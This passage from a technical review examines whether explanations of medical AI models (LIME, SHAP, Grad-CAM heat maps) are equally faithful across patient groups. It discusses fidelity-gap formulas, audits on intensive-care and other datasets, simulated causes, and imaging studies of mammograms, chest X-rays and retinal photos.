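A common localization score is the area shared by the highlighted region and the experts' outline, divided by the total area the two cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A simpler score is the share of images in which the most strongly highlighted point falls inside the outline.

Both scores require scans from diseased patients in every group, with the findings outlined. Saporta and colleagues found that the scores are generally lower for small findings. If one group tends to get scans earlier, when lesions are smaller, its localization scores may be lower even if its heat maps are just as faithful to the model.

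### Two formulas for the fidelity gap

Balagopalan and colleagues define two fidelity gaps. The first is the difference between the average fidelity for all patients and the fidelity for the worst-off group:

Δ = maxⱼ [F − Fⱼ]

F is the fidelity for all patients and Fⱼ is the fidelity for group j. The second takes the absolute difference between every pair of groups and averages these differences over all the pairs:

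Δᵍʳᵒᵘᵖ = [2 / (G(G − 1))] Σ |Fₖ − Fⱼ|

G is the number of groups, and the sum includes each pair once.

Suppose the explanations match the model for 864 of 900 patients in one group and 80 of 100 in another. Fidelity is 96% in the first group and 80% in the second, a difference of 16 points. Average fidelity across all patients is 94.4% (944 of 1,000), which would look reassuring in a product sheet, but fidelity in the second group is 14.4 points lower.

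The first formula depends on group sizes. If both groups had the same number of patients, the average would be 88% and the worst group would fall only 8 points below it, although its explanations would be no better. The second formula depends on the number of groups. With five groups, four at 96% and one at 80%, only four of the ten pairs differ, so the mean difference is 6.4 points. Reporting each group's fidelity and size avoids both problems.

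### How an explanation can change the apparent fairness of a model

An auditor might use explanations to judge whether a model is fair. For demographic parity, which compares the share of patients flagged in each group, Balagopalan and colleagues proved how far this can mislead. Let ε be the surrogate's prediction minus the model's prediction for one patient, so that E(x) = B(x) + ε. Averaging within each group and subtracting one group from the other gives

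parity gap of E = parity gap of B + (mean ε in group 1 − mean ε in group 0)

The explanation therefore distorts the model's parity gap by exactly the difference in mean signed error between the groups.

For example, suppose a model flags 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the surrogate flags 25 of each. The mean signed error is −0.05 for men and +0.05 for women. The difference of −0.10 cancels the model's gap of 0.10, so an auditor who looks only at the surrogate finds equal rates. A surrogate can also make a model that satisfies parity look biased, as when the model flags 20 of each group but the surrogate flags 20 men and 30 women.

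Extra flags and missing flags cancel out in this theorem, but both reduce the measured agreement. In the earlier example, the surrogate disagrees with the model about 36 patients in the large group and 20 in the small one. If half of the disagreements in each group are extra flags and half are missing ones, the mean signed error is zero in both groups, and the surrogate reproduces the model's parity gap exactly despite the 16-point fidelity gap. A surrogate could also match the model for 90% of men and 90% of women but distort parity by 20 points, if all its errors were missing flags for men and extra flags for women. An audit therefore needs to report both agreement and signed error for each group.

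The theorem applies only to explanations that make predictions, and only to demographic parity. A version for equal detection of disease would use only the patients who were actually ill, so the auditor would need their diagnoses.

### Similar heat maps are not equally good heat maps

For images, Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, propose an Explanation Consistency Score, which compares the average heat maps of two groups. Despite its name, it does not measure consistency across repeated runs. They developed it for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and calculated it in three steps:

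1. Scale each patient's heat map so that its values add up to 1.
2. Average the maps within each group to get μ₁ and μ₂.
3. Calculate 1 − JS(μ₁ ‖ μ₂).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The score runs from 0 to 1, and identical average maps score 1.

The score can be high even when the heat maps are more faithful for one group than the other. Suppose that in each group, half the patients have a lesion in the upper part of the retina and half in the lower part, and that the model always relies on the lesion. If every heat map highlights the correct part in the first group and the wrong part in the second, both average maps still cover the upper and lower parts equally, so the score is 1.

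Djoumessi and Berens also measured how closely individual maps resembled their own group's average, to check whether averaging had hidden differences in variability. This check would miss the swapped maps, because they vary exactly as much as the correct ones. A method that traces the outline of the eye regardless of what the model has learned would also score well. The score is better at detecting that a model seems to rely on different parts of the image for different groups than at ruling out a difference in quality.

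Djoumessi and Berens acknowledge several limits. They included only correctly classified images, so the score does not cover cases where a good explanation might have exposed an error. Their heat maps also divided each 512 by 512 pixel image into only 16 by 16 cells, so each cell covered 1,024 pixels, although early lesions can be tiny.

### Different explanations and worse explanations

A low score does not prove there is a problem either. If one group has more advanced disease, its lesions may be larger or in different places, and faithful heat maps should reflect this. Djoumessi and Berens therefore also scored the two earliest grades of disease separately, comparing only patients with the same grade. This controls for grade but not for other differences in how the disease appears.

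Dai and colleagues similarly argue that if a model uses more inputs for one group, its lists of factors should be longer for that group, and that forcing them to be equally short would make them less faithful. They consider gaps in sparsity and stability ambiguous, because either the explanation method or the model may cause them, but they always attribute gaps in fidelity and consistency to the explanation method. That seems too strong for the prediction gap, which also depends on how sharply the model responds to noise.

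Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, try to unite the various definitions under one condition:

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

A is the patient group, and X_rel is everything relevant to the task except the group and its close stand-ins. Among patients who are alike in all relevant respects, the explanations should follow the same pattern in every group. Popoola and Sheppard treat existing measures as partial tests of this condition, which differ in what they compare and in how they allow for legitimate differences between patients:

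| Measure | What it compares | Allowance for legitimate differences |
|---|---|---|
| ΔVEF | Mean quality score in each group | None |
| ΔREF | Share of each group with a quality score above a cutoff | None |
| GPF_FAE | Attributions of similar patients from different groups | Matching |
| EDiff | Attributions for the same patient with the group changed | All other inputs held fixed |

Balagopalan and colleagues' second formula equals ΔVEF when there are two groups and the quality score is agreement. ΔREF can exaggerate small differences. If every man's explanation scores 0.81 and every woman's scores 0.79, ΔVEF is 0.02, but ΔREF with a cutoff of 0.80 is 1, the largest possible value.

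EDiff comes closest to the condition, but changing only the recorded sex can create an unusual patient. A man's record with the sex switched to female still has a typical man's hemoglobin and creatinine, which tend to be higher than a woman's. Someone also has to decide which inputs are relevant. This is harder in medicine than in lending, because age and sex often affect the risk of disease.

The condition does not require the explanation to match the model. A method that showed every patient the same list would satisfy it, but a faithful explanation of a model that uses sex would violate it, because it would correctly differ between otherwise identical men and women. The condition tests whether the model appears to reason the same way about both groups, not whether the explanations are equally accurate.

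Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Someone could build a model that behaves fairly on the inputs an auditor tests and unfairly on real patients, and its explanations would look the same as a fair model's.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found a way to separate two causes of group differences in written explanations. They had language models turn SHAP lists into text about credit, education and employment decisions. For each person, the prompt gave the person's real group, omitted it, or replaced it with another. Group differences that remain when the prompt omits the group come from the other inputs, and differences that appear when only the group changes come from the group label. They scored fidelity against the SHAP list, so a text could score perfectly and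 still be wrong about the model if the list was wrong.

### Small groups and many tests

Measured gaps between groups partly reflect chance. With 80 matches among 100 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the group's fidelity runs from about 71% to 87%. With 8 matches among 10 patients, it runs from about 49% to 94%. Lunit's test set had nine American Indian or Alaska Native women, and in a group that small, a single explanation would change the result by 11 percentage points. One comparison available to Van den Bulck and colleagues had 98 foreign workers in one group and 2 people in the other.

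Chance also inflates the measured gaps, because an absolute difference cannot be negative. If the true fidelity is 90% in two groups of 100 patients, the measured gap will average about 3.4 points. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether their gaps were greater than zero over five repeats. If they applied the test to the absolute gaps, which are nearly always positive, five positive values would be enough for significance. A better check is to shuffle the group labels many times and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

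The problem is worse for combinations such as older Black women. Balagopalan and colleagues left such groups out because the samples were too small. Popoola and Sheppard describe an alternative for stability scores, which pulls each small group's score toward the overall mean:

adjusted score = α × group score + (1 − α) × mean score, where α = n / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of patients in the group and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If λ is 30 and the overall mean is 0.94, a group of 10 patients with a score of 0.60 gets an adjusted score of 0.855. The adjustment makes the estimate steadier, but it can hide a real problem in the groups with the least data.

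Testing many combinations of methods, models and measures produces false positives. Dai and colleagues ran 162 tests and found 30 significant differences at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 8, so some of the 30 are probably real, but it is unclear which. They do not mention correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides 5% by 162, which requires a p-value below about 0.0003. But each test compared only five averages per group, and the smallest p-value it could normally produce was about 0.008, so no difference could have met that threshold, however large.

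### Different rates of disease

Agreement can be misleading when the model flags few patients. Suppose it flags 20% of men and 2% of women, and a surrogate never flags anyone. The surrogate agrees with the model for 80% of men and 98% of women. The 18-point gap makes the explanations look much better for women, but the surrogate has learned nothing about either group.

An alternative is the AUROC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random patient the model flagged above a random patient it did not flag. The useless surrogate would score 0.5 for both groups, no better than guessing. But the AUROC is unreliable when the model flags few patients. In one experiment on intensive-care records, where the model flagged about 3% of patients, Balagopalan and colleagues measured gaps of at most 0.6 points in agreement but up to 6.6 points in AUROC.

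Tests that alter the inputs may also work differently for ill and healthy patients. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) found that the effect of altering inputs can vary substantially between the classes a model predicts, and that the alterations that worked best overall often had the effects that differed most between classes. Suppose the prediction gap averages 0.10 for ill patients and 0.02 for healthy ones in every group. A group in which half the patients are ill will average 0.06, and one in which a tenth are ill will average 0.028. Comparing the groups separately for ill and healthy patients removes this false difference.

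Researchers rarely know the correct explanation, so they cannot easily tell whether a score reflects the quality of the explanation or a flaw in the test. Some build artificial problems in which they know the correct explanation. Baer et al. (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated time series with informative features at known positions, so they could compare scores based on altering the inputs with scores based on the true positions. *AttributionLab* (2023) compared scores based on altering images with a designed ground truth and found them unreliable, because altered images can change a network's output just because they differ from its training data. If a patient group is rare in the training data, its altered images may differ from that data even more, and its explanations could get worse scores without being less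 faithful.

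## Gaps found in data tables and what causes them

Most measurements of fidelity gaps come from data tables, in which each person is a row and each input, such as age or a lab value, is a column. Two teams published audits of this kind in 2022. Only one used medical records, and the gaps it found in those records were far smaller than its headline figure.

### The audit that included intensive-care records

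Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often explanations matched the model in four public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network without the group label. They explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates, which imitate the model for everyone at once. One surrogate was a small decision tree, and the other was a generalized additive model, which fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results.

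The last two columns show LIME's shortfall, meaning how many percentage points its fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average for everyone.

| Prediction | People | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 races | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | 2 sexes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
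| Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | 2 races | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The headline figure, a shortfall of up to 21%, comes from data on law students and should not be quoted as an estimate for patients. Because 95% of the students passed, the researchers trained the models on an artificially even mix of passes and failures. When they kept the real mix, LIME's average difference between race groups for the neural network fell from 12.2 points to 2.9, but the decision tree's AUROC gap rose from 5.8 points to 21.7. The test set also had only about 2,000 students across five race groups.

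For intensive care, LIME's fidelity to the neural network differed by 1.4 points between men and women. With about 2,100 patients in the test set, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.8 points on average, even if LIME matched the network for 95% of patients of each sex. The real gap could therefore be close to zero.

The largest intensive-care gap was an 8.1-point difference in AUROC between the sexes, for the decision tree that imitated the logistic regression. The logistic regression's own AUROC for predicting death differed by only 3.6 points, so an audit of the model alone would have missed most of this gap.

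However, the 8.1-point gap is based on few patients. The logistic regression flagged about 4% of patients, or roughly 40 of each sex in the test set. A standard formula suggests that, with so few patients, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points. The gap varied little over five repeats, but the logistic regression's own results barely varied either, which suggests that all five repeats used the same test patients. If so, the repeats cannot show whether the gap would appear in other patients. The same tree's simple agreement with the model differed by only 1.2 points between the sexes.

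Low fidelity for everyone may be a bigger problem than the gaps. The decision tree that imitated the neural network on intensive-care records had an average AUROC of 73.4%, where random guessing would score 50%. The gap between the sexes was only 3.0 points, so closing it would still leave both with a poor explanation.

Balagopalan and colleagues identified the group with the worst explanations in 16 combinations of dataset, model and global surrogate. It was the largest group in seven, the smallest in six and a group of intermediate size in three. In all four combinations that used intensive-care records, it was the less numerous sex. An auditor who checked only the smallest group would have missed the worst explanations in ten of the 16 combinations.

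### Shorter explanations had larger gaps

SHAP shows no gap in agreement when it uses all the inputs, but clinicians rarely see them all. Rahman and colleagues showed intensive-care staff a deterioration tool that listed three factors per patient. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to fewer inputs on the intensive-care records, its gap grew, and so did LIME's. The income data showed a similar pattern. For the global surrogates, the gap increased with the number of inputs, although small decision trees sometimes had larger gaps.

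A list of only the top few inputs can explain less of the prediction for one patient group than for another if the model's predictions for that group depend on more inputs. Suppose a sepsis model starts from a risk of 0.10 and predicts 0.60 for both a man and a woman. For the man, the top three inputs contribute 0.45 and the rest contribute 0.05. For the woman, the top three contribute 0.25 and ten smaller inputs contribute the other 0.25. A three-item list therefore accounts for a risk of 0.55 for the man but only 0.35 for the woman. If the cutoff is 0.50, the woman's list puts her below it although the model puts her above it, while the man's list agrees with the model. This happens even though every score on both lists is correct.

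If women's risk more often depends on many small factors, a display that shows only the top few factors will produce a fidelity gap that the underlying method doesn't have. A hospital should therefore test the list that clinicians will see. Software that calculates 22 scores and displays the top three could pass an audit of all 22 and still give one group worse explanations.

### The audit without medical data

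Dai and colleagues tested more methods and measures, but none of their data were medical. They used records of credit applicants, school students and criminal defendants, and compared sexes in the first two datasets and races in the third. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset and explained both models with six methods.

| Measure | Significant differences | Tests |
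|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap | 11 | 36 |
| Sparsity | 11 | 36 |
| Stability | 5 | 36 |
| Match with the model's largest weights | 2 | 18 |
| Consistency | 1 | 36 |

The 30 significant differences make up 18.5% of the tests, well above the 5% expected by chance. But this excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests were not corrected for multiple testing and many of them repeat each other. For the logistic regression on credit data, the prediction gap gave a p-value of 0.032 with LIME, with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. A logistic regression has one fixed weight per input, and all three methods more or less recover those weights, so the table probably counts one difference as three. The five values for each group also came from random splits of the same dataset, so a quirk in a few people's records could reappear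 in several splits.

The two significant differences in how well explanations matched the model's weights were both in the credit data, one with SHAP and one with integrated gradients. This measure can mark correct explanations from those methods as wrong, so the differences may come from the measure rather than the explanations.

Dai and colleagues conclude that disparities are more likely when the model is complex. Their prediction-gap results support this, since 7 of the 11 significant differences involved neural networks. The evidence is weaker when all measures are combined, with neural networks showing significant differences in 15 of 72 tests (21%) and logistic regressions in 15 of 90 (17%). Results varied more by explanation method than by model. Integrated gradients had significant differences in 9 of 27 tests and SHAP in 8, but MAPLE, another method that fits simple models to nearby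 cases, had only 1.

The two audits show that fidelity gaps can occur and that their size depends heavily on the dataset, the model and the measure. They aren't enough to estimate a typical gap size for medicine.

### Simulating the causes

The cause of a gap is hard to find in real data because groups differ in many ways at once. Mhasawade and colleagues therefore simulated 20,000 people in two groups, with two inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. They changed one property of the data at a time, trained logistic regressions and neural networks, and compared how closely LIME's explanations matched the model in each group. They also trained each model with and without the group label.

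| Cause | Meaning | Largest gap, neural network (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | One group has few people in the training data | 1.6 |
| Covariate shift | The training data lack some kinds of people from one group | 4.5 |
| Concept shift | The same input value implies a different risk in each group | 27.6 |
| Omitted variable | The model lacks an input that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

**Sample size.** In the simulation, raising the smaller group's share of the data from 5% to 50% had almost no effect on models without the group label, whose gap stayed near 0.2 points. The neural network that received the label had a larger gap, which fell to 1.1 points when the groups were equal in size. The label had no bearing on the outcome, so the network had probably learned a false link from the few examples it had. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the intensive-care results either. When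 Balagopalan and colleagues trained the logistic regression on equal numbers of men and women, the decision tree's AUROC gap fell only from 8.1 points to 5.8.

**Covariate shift.** If doctors measured young patients' lactate only when the patients already looked very ill, a model's training data would include few young patients with low lactate. More of them would appear in the data once the hospital tested everyone. Mhasawade and colleagues simulated this by removing people with low values of one input from one group's training data. When the remaining values covered only 20% of the range in the test data, the neural network had a gap of 0.8 points without the group label and 4.5 points with it. With full coverage, both gaps fell to 0.2 points.

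Concept shift occurs when the same value predicts different outcomes in different groups. Muscle produces creatinine, so a creatinine level that is normal for a muscular young man can be a sign of poor kidney function in a small elderly woman. In the simulation, the neural network's gap without the group label rose from 3.7 points under moderate concept shift to 27.6 under high shift. With the label, it rose from 1.5 to 5.9.

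The 27.6 points come from an extreme setting, in which a one-unit rise in the input added 0.5 to the score used to generate the outcome in one group and subtracted 1.5 in the other. This would be like a lab value whose rise meant higher risk for men but lower risk for women. The simulation did not test the kind of difference that is more common in medicine, as with creatinine, where a higher value signals a problem in both sexes but at different levels.

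**Omitted variable.** A model that predicts bleeding might lack data on which patients take blood thinners. The neural network's gap was 0.3 points when the missing input had a moderate effect on the outcome and 1.6 points when the effect was three times as strong. A network given the input had a gap of about 0.1 points in both cases.

The logistic regressions generally had smaller fidelity gaps, which stayed below 0.6 points under high concept shift. A logistic regression cannot represent an input that works in opposite directions in two groups, so LIME can still imitate it easily. The smaller gaps don't benefit patients, because the difference in the model's accuracy between the groups grew as the shift increased. A hospital that chose a model by its fidelity gap alone might get one that is easy to explain but inaccurate for one group.

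### The same causes in real data

When Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the experiments on the income data, several effects changed direction. Leaving out nationality, which they treated as a cause of income, reduced the neural network's gap from 8.3 points to 7.0, although omitting a relevant input had increased the gap in the simulation. Adding the group label under concept shift increased the gap from 6.7 points to 7.8, although it had reduced the gap in the simulation. For some models, the gap even grew as the training data became more similar to the test data.

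They suggest that the relationships in the income data are non-linear and that the groups differ in how predictable they are. The neural network's accuracy differed by 13 points between men and women in the income data, but by only 0.1 points in the simulation. This seems plausible, but it means that the simulation cannot predict what a given change will do in a hospital. The simulation does show that each cause can produce a gap under some conditions. It tested only LIME explanations that included all the inputs, so it does not show how the causes affect SHAP or explanations that list only a few inputs.

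### Curved relationships

A more general reason for gaps is that LIME fits a straight line to a model that may be curved. Popoola and Sheppard argue that the fit will be worse for groups whose records lie where the model bends sharply.

Potassium is an example, because both low and high levels are dangerous. Suppose a model predicts these risks for patients who are otherwise alike:

| Potassium (mmol/L) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
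|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For a patient with a potassium level of 5, LIME might compare the model's predictions at 4, 5 and 6. These lie on a straight line, so the surrogate fits them exactly and gives potassium a slope of 0.2 per unit. For a patient at 4, LIME would compare the predictions at 3, 4 and 5. The best straight line through these is flat, so potassium gets a score of zero, even though a change of one unit in either direction would triple the risk. If one group has more kidney disease, and so more patients near 5, LIME will describe the role of potassium better for that group. The model and the method are the same for both groups, and the gap comes from where each group's patients lie on the curve.

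The evidence mostly supports this explanation, with one exception. On the three non-medical datasets, LIME's average AUROC for imitating the logistic regression was at least 99.9%, compared with 93.5% to 99.0% for the neural network. On the intensive-care records, it was lower for the logistic regression (84.2%) than for the neural network (92.6%). A logistic regression has a straight boundary between the patients it flags and those it doesn't, so curvature is unlikely to explain the 84.2%. The small number of flagged patients may have contributed.

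Popoola and Sheppard also argue that minority groups get less reliable explanations because the model was trained on few records like theirs. In a simulation by Mhasawade and colleagues, however, a small group had almost no gap in explanation quality when its records were a fair sample of its members, unless the model also received the group label. Missing some kinds of patients widened the gap more than having few patients did.

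### Group information in other inputs

Leaving sex or race out of a model doesn't remove the information, because other inputs reveal it. Balagopalan and colleagues could predict group membership from the remaining inputs clearly better than chance in all four of their datasets. So a model can behave differently for each group without receiving the label.

The neural network without the label may have had such a large gap under concept shift because it could learn a different rule for each group. In that simulation, one group's values of the shifted input were about 0.7 higher on average, so the network could often infer a person's group from the two inputs together. Learning separate rules would make the model sharply nonlinear, and a straight-line surrogate would approximate it badly.

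Balagopalan and colleagues tested the idea on the intensive-care records by keeping only 10 inputs that carried almost no information about sex. A classifier could identify a patient's sex from these inputs with an AUROC of only 0.54. The global surrogates' gaps in agreement then almost disappeared, although some larger AUROC gaps remained. However, cutting the inputs from 49 to 10 also makes the model simpler and easier to imitate. Removing 39 randomly chosen inputs would have shown how much of the improvement came from simplicity. The same approach failed on the law-school data, where the models trained on the remaining inputs gave every student the same prediction.

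Removing such inputs would often be a bad idea in medicine. Hemoglobin and creatinine both carry information about sex, and a model without them would be worse at detecting disease.

A gap can also arise when neither the model nor the explanation method responds to group membership. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models explaining credit, education and employment decisions made mistakes on certain input values regardless of the person's group, but those values were more common in some groups than in others. This result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A medical equivalent would be a method that handles very high creatinine values badly and therefore produces worse explanations for groups with more kidney disease.

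### Later work on health records

Later work on health records has only partly confirmed the early findings. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how giving a model a patient's age and race affects explanations of its predictions. The researchers used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients from one large hospital, to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. They explained the predictions with integrated gradients and tested the explanations by keeping only the inputs ranked most important, which should preserve the prediction, and by removing those inputs, which should change it.

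The table shows the change in percentage points after the model received age and race. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Group | Patients | Accuracy | Keeping top inputs | Removing top inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −2.3 |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | +0.4 | +2.4 | +4.9 |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Non-white, 18–45 | 696 | −2.2 | +0.7 | +5.6 |

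For young non-white patients, predictions got worse while explanations got better on both tests. For older white patients, predictions improved slightly but explanations got worse on the removal test. Cornelis and colleagues also proved that a model can keep the same accuracy for every group while its explanations improve for one group and get worse for another. In their example, a pneumonia model already predicts perfectly from X-ray findings. Adding the white cell count cannot improve its accuracy, but the explanation may then attribute the prediction partly to each, making the reason less clear.

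These changes may not be real, however. Cornelis and colleagues calculated how reliable any statistical test of them could be, using the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates. Guessing gives an error of 50%. For the smallest improvement they considered worthwhile, 0.2 points, the error would be at least 40% in the worst case, whichever test they chose. They also derived a minimum group size for yes-or-no predictions:

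m ≥ ln(1 + 4 × 2ᵏ × (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

Here k is the number of yes-or-no attributes, v is the highest acceptable error and ε is the size of the effect. With two attributes and an acceptable error of 25%, detecting an effect of 5 points takes about 640 patients per group, and detecting an effect of 1 point takes about 16,000. The smallest group in the table had 696. These numbers are minimums, because a larger group doesn't guarantee that a good test exists.

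The results were firmer when the model predicted the length of stay itself instead of a yes-or-no answer. On the removal test, explanations got worse for both older groups and better for both younger ones, and the calculation showed no such barrier to testing the change. This supports the general claim that explanation quality on health records can depend on the patient group. It doesn't replicate the earlier audit, because Cornelis and colleagues measured how explanations changed after the model received new inputs, not how much their quality differed between groups.

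Many studies of health records report results that resemble an explanation audit but do not test whether explanation quality differs between patient groups. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports that all 16 patient subgroups passed its fairness thresholds, but those thresholds apply only to prediction errors. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Predicting Early Onset Hypertension in the US* compares error rates between groups and uses SHAP to find the most influential inputs within each group. If blood pressure ranks first for men and weight ranks first for women, the rankings alone cannot show whether the model uses these inputs differently for men and women or SHAP is wrong about one group.

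*OmniTFT* presents a forecasting model for intensive care and examines the stability of its SHAP explanations using repeated training runs, different reference patients and 2,000 random resamples of the patients. It also compares subgroups by sex, age and completeness of records. The last comparison is useful because patients with many missing values may get worse explanations whatever their sex or race. However, a stable explanation can still be wrong about the model. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* examines another possible cause, testing on UK primary-care records how the rarity of a disease affects the consistency of LIME and SHAP. If rarity matters, groups with different rates of disease could get explanations of different quality.

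A finding of no gap is also hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, lists three possible reasons for such a finding: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity. The audit's output looks the same in all three cases. The study covers audits of predictions, but the problem applies equally to audits of explanations. A report of "no significant difference in fidelity" between groups of 700 and 8,000 patients is of little use unless it includes the smallest difference the test could have detected.

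## Gaps found in heat maps and written explanations

Fidelity is harder to measure for scans and photos than for data tables, so most image studies instead check whether heat maps point to the disease, or whether two patient groups get similar maps on average. Written explanations are also hard to test, because a sentence can describe the patient accurately while misstating how the model reached its output.

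### Mammograms of dense breasts

Dense breasts contain a high share of glandular and fibrous tissue. This tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumors do, and can hide them. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested whether heat maps also locate cancers less reliably in dense breasts. Radiologists had outlined the cancers on the study's 1,345 mammograms, which came from 751 patients. Dense breasts appeared in 632 of the mammograms.

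Jaheen trained three convolutional networks to tell malignant breast lesions from benign ones, and used three methods to explain their predictions: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blurs one part of the image at a time and records how far the malignancy score falls. A map counted as a hit if its hottest point lay within 5 millimeters of the cancer. Grad-CAM hit 58% of cancers in non-dense breasts and 44% in dense ones. A randomly placed point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance does not explain the gap.

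The study also measured how much heat the cancer received compared with the rest of the breast. Apart from a small correction that keeps the score finite, the formula is

lift = log₂ { [E / a] ÷ [(1 − E) / (1 − a)] }

E is the share of the map's heat inside the cancer, and a is the share of the breast that the cancer covers. If a cancer covers 1.3% of the breast and receives 5% of the heat, its pixels get, on average, about four times as much heat as pixels elsewhere, which is a lift of 2 bits. A map that spreads its heat evenly has a lift of zero for a cancer of any size.

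The mix of cancers differed between the groups. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% of those in non-dense breasts, and heat maps were worse at locating calcifications than solid masses. Jaheen therefore adjusted the gaps for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and several other features. Negative numbers mean worse maps for dense breasts.

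| Gap, dense minus non-dense | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per 100 cancers | −14.1 | −10.4 | −12.7 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted | −7.6 | −3.7 | −6.8 |
| Lift in bits | −0.86 | −0.62 | −1.27 |
| Lift in bits, adjusted | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.56 |

Among the adjusted results, only occlusion's gap in lift remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of that gap came from EfficientNet, where it was −1.19 bits, compared with −0.07 for ResNet-50. A follow-up analysis let the adjustment differ between methods and fitted the data better. In that analysis, all three gaps in lift were about −0.2 bits and none was significant.

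Whether the analysis should adjust for lesion type is debatable. If dense tissue hides solid masses, the cancers that radiologists find there will more often be calcifications. Lesion type is then part of how density makes the maps worse, and adjusting for it removes a real effect. When Jaheen adjusted only for breast size, viewing angle and a marker of where the image came from, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits. A woman with dense breasts is likely to get a worse map either way, but the developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

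The networks themselves seem to be part of the cause of the clear gap in localization between dense and non-dense breasts. Jaheen erased each cancer by filling it in from the surrounding tissue, and compared the drop in the malignancy score with the drop after erasing other parts of the breast. Erasing the cancer made less difference in dense breasts, so the networks relied on it less. A heat map that highlights areas outside the cancer may therefore accurately show what the network used. In a separate test that removed the most and least highlighted pixels, the maps' fidelity did not differ significantly between dense and non-dense breasts after adjustment.

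The images were digitized films from a single dataset and included only lesions that a radiologist had found. Cancers completely hidden by dense tissue were missing, so the results may not apply to screening with modern digital mammograms.

### Chest X-rays of men and women

In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps for 500 X-rays of men and 500 of women, half of each with pneumonia. They trained the same network five times and averaged the maps, which reduces random variation between training runs. They then measured the share of each map's heat that fell inside the lungs.

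| Prediction | Men (%) | Women (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.7 | 60.8 | 3.9 (1.6 to 6.4) |
| Pneumonia, correct | 61.8 | 58.3 | 3.5 (−1.2 to 8.2) |
| No pneumonia, correct | 71.5 | 68.1 | 3.3 (0.7 to 6.1) |
| Pneumonia, false alarm | 48.9 | 42.0 | 6.9 (−1.6 to 15.3) |
| No pneumonia, missed case | 62.8 | 60.6 | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not reflect a difference in the quality of the maps, because the measure depends on how much of the image the lungs fill. If they filled 40% of the average man's X-ray and 36% of the average woman's, maps that spread heat evenly over the whole image would produce a gap of 4 points. Haupt and colleagues did not subtract this baseline, although Jaheen did so for breast cancers.

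The measure is also lenient, because heat in the left lung counts in full even when the pneumonia is in the right lung. The dataset included boxes that experts had drawn around the pneumonia, but Haupt and colleagues used them only to illustrate examples. They caution that Grad-CAM's heat often extends to ribs and image borders, and they describe the sex difference as a reason for further tests. Breast shadows and other soft tissue might explain the difference, but the team did not test this.

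The network was also less accurate for women. It raised 73 false alarms among 250 women without pneumonia and 55 among 250 men without it. In both sexes, the heat maps for false alarms had the least heat inside the lungs, and women's had less than men's. The misplaced heat might help women if radiologists doubt a pneumonia prediction when the map highlights a shoulder. A map with all its heat in the lungs would look better but give radiologists no reason to doubt a false alarm.

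Research on brain scans has used heat maps for a different purpose, to find the regions that matter to a network's classification. Dibaji, Ospel and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in brain MRI using deep learning toward fairer healthcare outcomes*, trained a network to recognize sex from 2,110 scans of healthy people, and it was right for 87% of the test scans. They averaged the heat maps of the correctly classified scans to find these regions. *Unveiling the black box*, a review of explanations for medical images, describes an earlier study by Stanley and colleagues that examined how such regions vary between demographic groups. Neither study design shows whether the maps are more faithful for one sex, because the important regions may themselves differ between men and women.

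Dibaji and colleagues' network made biased predictions for very large and very small brains, which suggests that it used overall size as a clue to sex. Women's skull volume is on average 10–15% smaller than men's. A heat map can highlight regions of the brain, but it cannot show that the size of the whole brain influenced the prediction.

### Retinal photos from five ethnic groups

Djoumessi and Berens compared heat maps between ethnic groups using 90,595 photos of the retina. They trained a network to detect any stage of diabetic retinopathy and explained its predictions with Score-CAM and SmoothGradCAM++, which are variants of Grad-CAM. They then scored how similar each group's average map was to those of the other groups, where 1 means identical.

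The table shows the results for Score-CAM. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the network detected, and grade 1 is the earliest stage of the disease.

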